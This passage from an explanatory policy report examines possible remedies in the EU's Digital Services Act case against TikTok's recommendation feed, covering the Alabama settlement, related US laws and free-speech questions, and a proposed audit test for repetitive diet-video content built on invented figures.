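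TikTok can now reply in writing, and the Commission will consult the European Board for Digital Services. If the Commission confirms its view, it can issue a non-compliance decision and a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. TikTok can instead offer changes for the Commission to accept, as Infobae's *La Unión Europea acusó a TikTok de empujar a sus usuarios* (2026) explains. By late November the Commission had accused TikTok of breaking EU rules five times and had not fined it.

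### What each remedy changes

| Part of the service | Example of a remedy | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| The objective, or what the ranking rewards | Ignore viewing time and give stated preferences more weight | Endless scrolling |
| The controls | A "not interested" button that keeps working | The feeds of people who never press it |
| The alternative | A feed without profiling | The feeds of everyone who stays on For You |
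| The session | Breaks, daily limits and night-time blocks | Which videos the software selects |

#### Changing the objective

In this invented example, Ines has pressed "not interested" on a diet video, and the system is choosing between another diet video and a music video. It gives each video 0.01 points per second of predicted watch time, adds the probability of a like, and subtracts a penalty if she has rejected the subject.

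| | Diet video | Music video |
|---|---|---|
| Expected viewing time | 40 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Points for viewing time | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Points for a like | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Penalty | −0.20 | 0 |
| **Score** | **0.25** | **0.23** |
| Score without viewing time | −0.15 | 0.08 |
| Score with double the penalty | 0.05 | 0.23 |

The diet video ranks higher even though Ines has asked not to see it. Removing viewing time from the calculation would reverse the order, but so would doubling the penalty, and the system could then still use viewing time for subjects she has not rejected. The larger penalty looks like the less disruptive remedy for people who press the button, but it would not help someone who lingers on diet videos every night and never presses it.

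Dropping viewing time would make the feed worse for some users. At the 5% engagement rate mentioned earlier, a new user's first hundred videos yield about five reactions but a hundred viewing times. The system would take longer to detect that someone likes cycling, especially if that person rarely reacts to videos. None of the experiments described earlier removed viewing time alone, so the size of this loss is unknown. TikTok could measure it in a trial and show the Commission the result.

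A platform could limit the loss by ignoring viewing time only for sensitive subjects. Somebody would have to decide which subjects are sensitive, and software would have to identify videos about them without also flagging videos about recovery from an eating disorder.

Other engagement signals could take the place of viewing time. A platform that stops counting seconds can still record whether the user finished the video, replayed it or quickly swiped past it, which is nearly the same information. If it drops these signals too, the feed will depend more on likes, shares and comments, including angry comments. An order to stop using viewing time would therefore have to define it broadly. It would also have to cover retrieval, ranking and the trials staff use to choose between versions of the feed, since all three can reward viewing time.

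In September 2026, the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would forbid platforms to rely solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Officials told Martin that the TikTok investigation directly inspired this provision. The word "solely" could leave a large loophole, because a platform might comply by adding a list of favourite topics with a tiny weight, which would hardly change the feed.

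#### Making the controls work

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, tested YouTube's controls in *Does This Button Work?* (2022), using data from 22,722 volunteers. A browser extension added a button for rejecting a video. Depending on the volunteer's group, pressing it sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or nothing. Mozilla counted later recommendations that resembled the rejected videos. Compared with the button that sent nothing, "don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of these unwanted recommendations, and removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%. "Dislike" prevented 12% and "not interested" 11%.

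The same button worked better in a later test. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2024), Liu, Wu and Resnick had automated accounts watch many videos on one topic and then try to remove that topic from their recommendations. Repeatedly pressing "not interested" removed an average of 88% of the topic's recommendations from the home page. The researchers also surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube, and 44% did not know the button existed.

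YouTube may have improved the button between the two tests, but the difference could also come from how the button was used. The automated accounts rejected one topic over and over, while Mozilla's volunteers used YouTube normally and rejected whatever bothered them. A control that works for someone who keeps rejecting the same topic may do little for an ordinary user.

Neither result transfers directly to TikTok. People can reject a video on YouTube's home page before watching it, but on TikTok the video is already playing, so a user who takes ten seconds to find the button may add to the viewing time that the system learns from.

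Isola criticises TikTok's risk report for measuring its tools by how many people adopt them. Adoption figures can't show whether a tool works, because two million people could press a button and still get the same videos a week later.

#### Offering a feed without profiling

Only 0.2% of TikTok's users choose the version without profiling that Article 38 of the DSA requires, according to an unnamed Commission official who spoke to Politico. Infobae and Világgazdaság repeat the figure from Politico's report, so it remains one official's claim. If it holds for TikTok's 189 million monthly users in the EU, about 378,000 people would be choosing that version.

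At that level of use, the option can barely reduce repetition across the platform. Even if it removed every long run of diet videos for the people who chose it, the total number of such runs on the platform would fall by only about 0.2%, assuming those people had been getting as many as everyone else.

Many of the 99.8% of TikTok users who use the personalised feed may prefer it, but others may not know about the alternative or may never change a default. The alternative may also be dull. To separate these explanations, TikTok could give a random group of consenting adults the non-profiled feed for a month, with an easy way to switch back, and count how many keep it. Asking people to choose between two labels would be less informative, because they would not know what the other feed was like.

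#### Interrupting the session

Breaks and time limits reduce how much of a feed people see. If Ines watches for four hours at 30 seconds a video and 40% of her feed is about dieting, she sees 192 diet videos. A two-hour limit cuts this to 96, but 40% of her feed is still about dieting. The limit has no effect on someone who uses TikTok for 93 minutes a day, the French average.

The timing of a pause also affects whom it reaches. TikTok's settlement with Alabama provides for a pause after 15 minutes of continuous use, or about 30 videos at the same speed. The donated histories described earlier had average sessions of 22 to 31 videos, so the first pause would come near the end of an average session. The later pauses, at 60 and 90 minutes, would reach the people who have the most trouble stopping, if users can't dismiss the pauses with a tap.

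Session limits suit a case about compulsive use, like the one the Commission opened in February. They are a poorly targeted remedy for repetition, because they cut football and diet videos equally.

The European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026) notes two other DSA provisions that affect design. One bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or impair their ability to make free and informed decisions, and the other, Article 28, requires platforms to protect minors. The ban on deceptive interfaces also covers platforms too small to have the risk duties. An overseer of a smaller app could use it against a company that hid its "not interested" button, but it would be less useful against the ranking itself.

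### Alabama, state laws and free speech

Alabama announced its settlement with TikTok on 25 September 2026, three days before a trial was due to begin. The settlement is a consent decree, which has the force of a court order, and TikTok did not admit wrongdoing, according to Anews' *TikTok to pay Alabama $116M to settle youth safety lawsuit* (2026). TikTok must set a two-hour daily limit for teenagers in the state, block their access between midnight and 6 a.m., and interrupt long sessions.

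News reports differ on whether TikTok's settlement with Alabama makes a non-personalised feed the default for teenagers, which is the term that matters most for how posts are chosen. CBS News' *TikTok settles Alabama lawsuit over youth safety concerns* reports that teenagers will have the option of such a feed, while Digital Trends' *TikTok agrees to daily usage limits for teens* (2026) lists "a default non-personalized feed for teen users". If the share of people who would choose this feed is anywhere near 0.2%, an option would affect very few teenagers, while a default could affect most of them. Anyone checking TikTok's compliance should therefore start with the wording of the decree.

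The settlement sets enforceable limits, but only in Alabama. At least 27 other states and Washington, DC, have brought similar cases, according to Khaleej Times' *TikTok faces stricter age checks, new usage limits under Alabama settlement* (2026), and Alabama will receive more money if 40 other attorneys general sign similar agreements. Meta had reached a settlement with 47 states a month earlier, on terms CBS News calls roughly similar. By settling, TikTok avoided a trial that might have made its internal documents public and let researchers see how it had tested its feed.

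New York and California each passed a law in 2024 that restricts personalised feeds for minors unless a parent consents. New York's law takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general finalises its rules, which she proposed in September 2025. That same month, a federal appeals court refused to block most of California's law, which requires platforms to check users' ages from 1 January 2027. Legal challenges can quickly change either law's status, so an overseer should check it before relying on the law.

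Platforms object that such laws violate free speech, because choosing and ordering posts is a form of editing. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court agreed that a platform engages in protected expression when it applies its own standards to a feed. But it did not decide whether this also holds for an algorithm that responds only to users' behaviour. A company that insists its feed merely gives people what they want therefore weakens its claim to be an editor. In the Alabama case, TikTok has also invoked Section 230, a federal law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts.

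European Commission officials stressed that the November case was not about removing content. The objection still has some merit, because creators lose viewers if a regulator persuades a platform to show their lawful videos less often. A rule about signals, such as one that gives more weight to "not interested" on every subject, is easier to defend than an official list of subjects to suppress. Limits on repetition are between these two in how easy they are to defend, because they leave each video available but still require someone to decide which subjects they cover.

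### An acceptance test

One of Meta's promises of 30 November is that, within four months, users will be able to reach the form for reporting illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, The Brussels Times reports. Anybody can check whether Meta has done this. A promise to make a feed "less repetitive" needs an equally clear number. The following test uses invented figures and a hypothetical promise by TikTok to stop serving teenagers long runs of diet videos.

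1. **Define the metric.** Divide 200 consecutive selections into ten blocks of 20. An account fails if more than one block contains more than three diet videos. The overseer writes the definition of a diet video beforehand and has people check a sample of the labels.
2. **Set the threshold.** The feed passes if no more than four of 200 accounts fail. A feed that would fail 1% of such accounts in the long run then has a 95% chance of passing, and one that would fail 5% has a 3% chance.
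3. **Train the accounts.** All are registered as sixteen-year-olds. For a week, one set watches diet videos to the end and skips most others. A second set does the same, then presses "not interested" on every diet video for one day and afterwards treats all videos alike. A third set watches football videos to the end.
4. **Measure on day 14.** By then the second set has gone six days without pressing the button, so the test can detect a button that wears off.
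5. **Repeat the test around the change.** The overseer runs it once before the change, then again with fresh accounts. During the second run, TikTok gives the new feed to a random half of all teenage accounts for two weeks and reveals afterwards which half. It doesn't need to know which accounts belong to the overseer.

The overseer should check how the metric would score an ordinary feed. If 5% of a feed is diet videos in random order, about 1% of accounts fail by chance. At 10%, about 39% fail. The threshold therefore allows occasional diet videos but not a feed in which every tenth video is about dieting, even if the videos never come in a run. Psychologists might want a different limit, which they should set before anyone sees the results.

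| Accounts that fail, out of 200 in each group | Before the change | After the change | After a later update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch diet videos, new feed | – | 3 | 19 |
| Watch diet videos, old feed | 124 | 115 | – |
| Press "not interested", new feed | – | 2 | 4 |
| Press "not interested", old feed | 88 | 85 | – |
| Watch football videos, new feed | – | 136 | 138 |
| Watch football videos, old feed | 140 | 137 | – |

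The football accounts show whether test accounts can still influence the feed. A football account "fails" only in the sense that it gets runs of football videos, which TikTok has not promised to prevent. If the number of football accounts that failed had also dropped to three, that would have meant TikTok had either reduced personalisation for everyone or started to disregard the test accounts' behaviour.

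The new feed passes for both sets of diet accounts. The old feed still fails for 115 accounts that watch diet videos, so the improvement did not come from creators posting fewer of them.

The later update then breaks the safeguard for accounts that only watch, while the button still works. The update has probably increased the influence of viewing time or something similar, so the overseer knows where to look. TikTok should have to repair the feed or restore the previous version.

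#### Repeating the test

A platform like TikTok may adjust its model's parameters every few minutes, so nobody can run a two-week test after each adjustment. The overseer could instead require a test whenever the company's log records a change to the objective, the weights, the signals or the model's design. Monthly tests on dates the company can't predict would check for gradual drift and changes missing from the log.

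A good feed that passes each monthly test 95% of the time has almost an even chance of failing at least once in a year. A first failure should lead to a second test with fresh accounts, and only two failures in a row should count. The good feed would then fail in about 3% of years. The bad feed, in which 5% of accounts fail, would be caught about 95% of the time in any one month.

The programme needs at least 1,200 working accounts at a time during the comparison, and at least 600 once everyone has the new feed. That is a lot for outside researchers, because platforms often block their accounts. A regulator could run the tests itself or require TikTok to leave the accounts alone during the test, but it should not give TikTok a list of them.

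#### What failure would look like

A remedy can fail even when the main number looks good.

| Result | Possible explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Diet videos fall, but "wellness" videos with the same advice rise | The software recognises captions, not the message | Label a sample by what the videos recommend |
| The button works on day 9 but not on day 14 | The penalty fades while old viewing time still counts | The weights and how long each signal lasts |
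| Runs continue although viewing time is switched off | Finishing or replaying a video has replaced it | The full list of signals, including those used in retrieval |
| Test accounts pass, but real teenagers still get long runs | TikTok recognises the accounts, or they behave unlike teenagers | The company's logs and donated histories |
| Videos about recovery disappear along with diet videos | The limit covers too much | How often people who follow recovery accounts still get them |

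The comparison with real teenagers matters most, because the remedy is for them. The overseer could ask TikTok to calculate the same metric from its logs for a random sample of users aged 13 to 17, then itself recalculate part of it from the raw records. If 6% of these users failed before the change and 5.8% fail afterwards, TikTok has not kept its promise, even if the test accounts do well.

The logs don't record whether the teenagers feel better. To find out, the overseer would need to ask consenting users in both halves of the rollout about their sleep, mood and body image, and two weeks may be too short to detect a difference. If the runs of diet videos disappear but the users' answers don't improve, TikTok has still kept its promise about which videos it selects. The limit may be too loose, the harm may have begun before the change, or the diet videos may not have been the main cause,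 and each would call for a different remedy.
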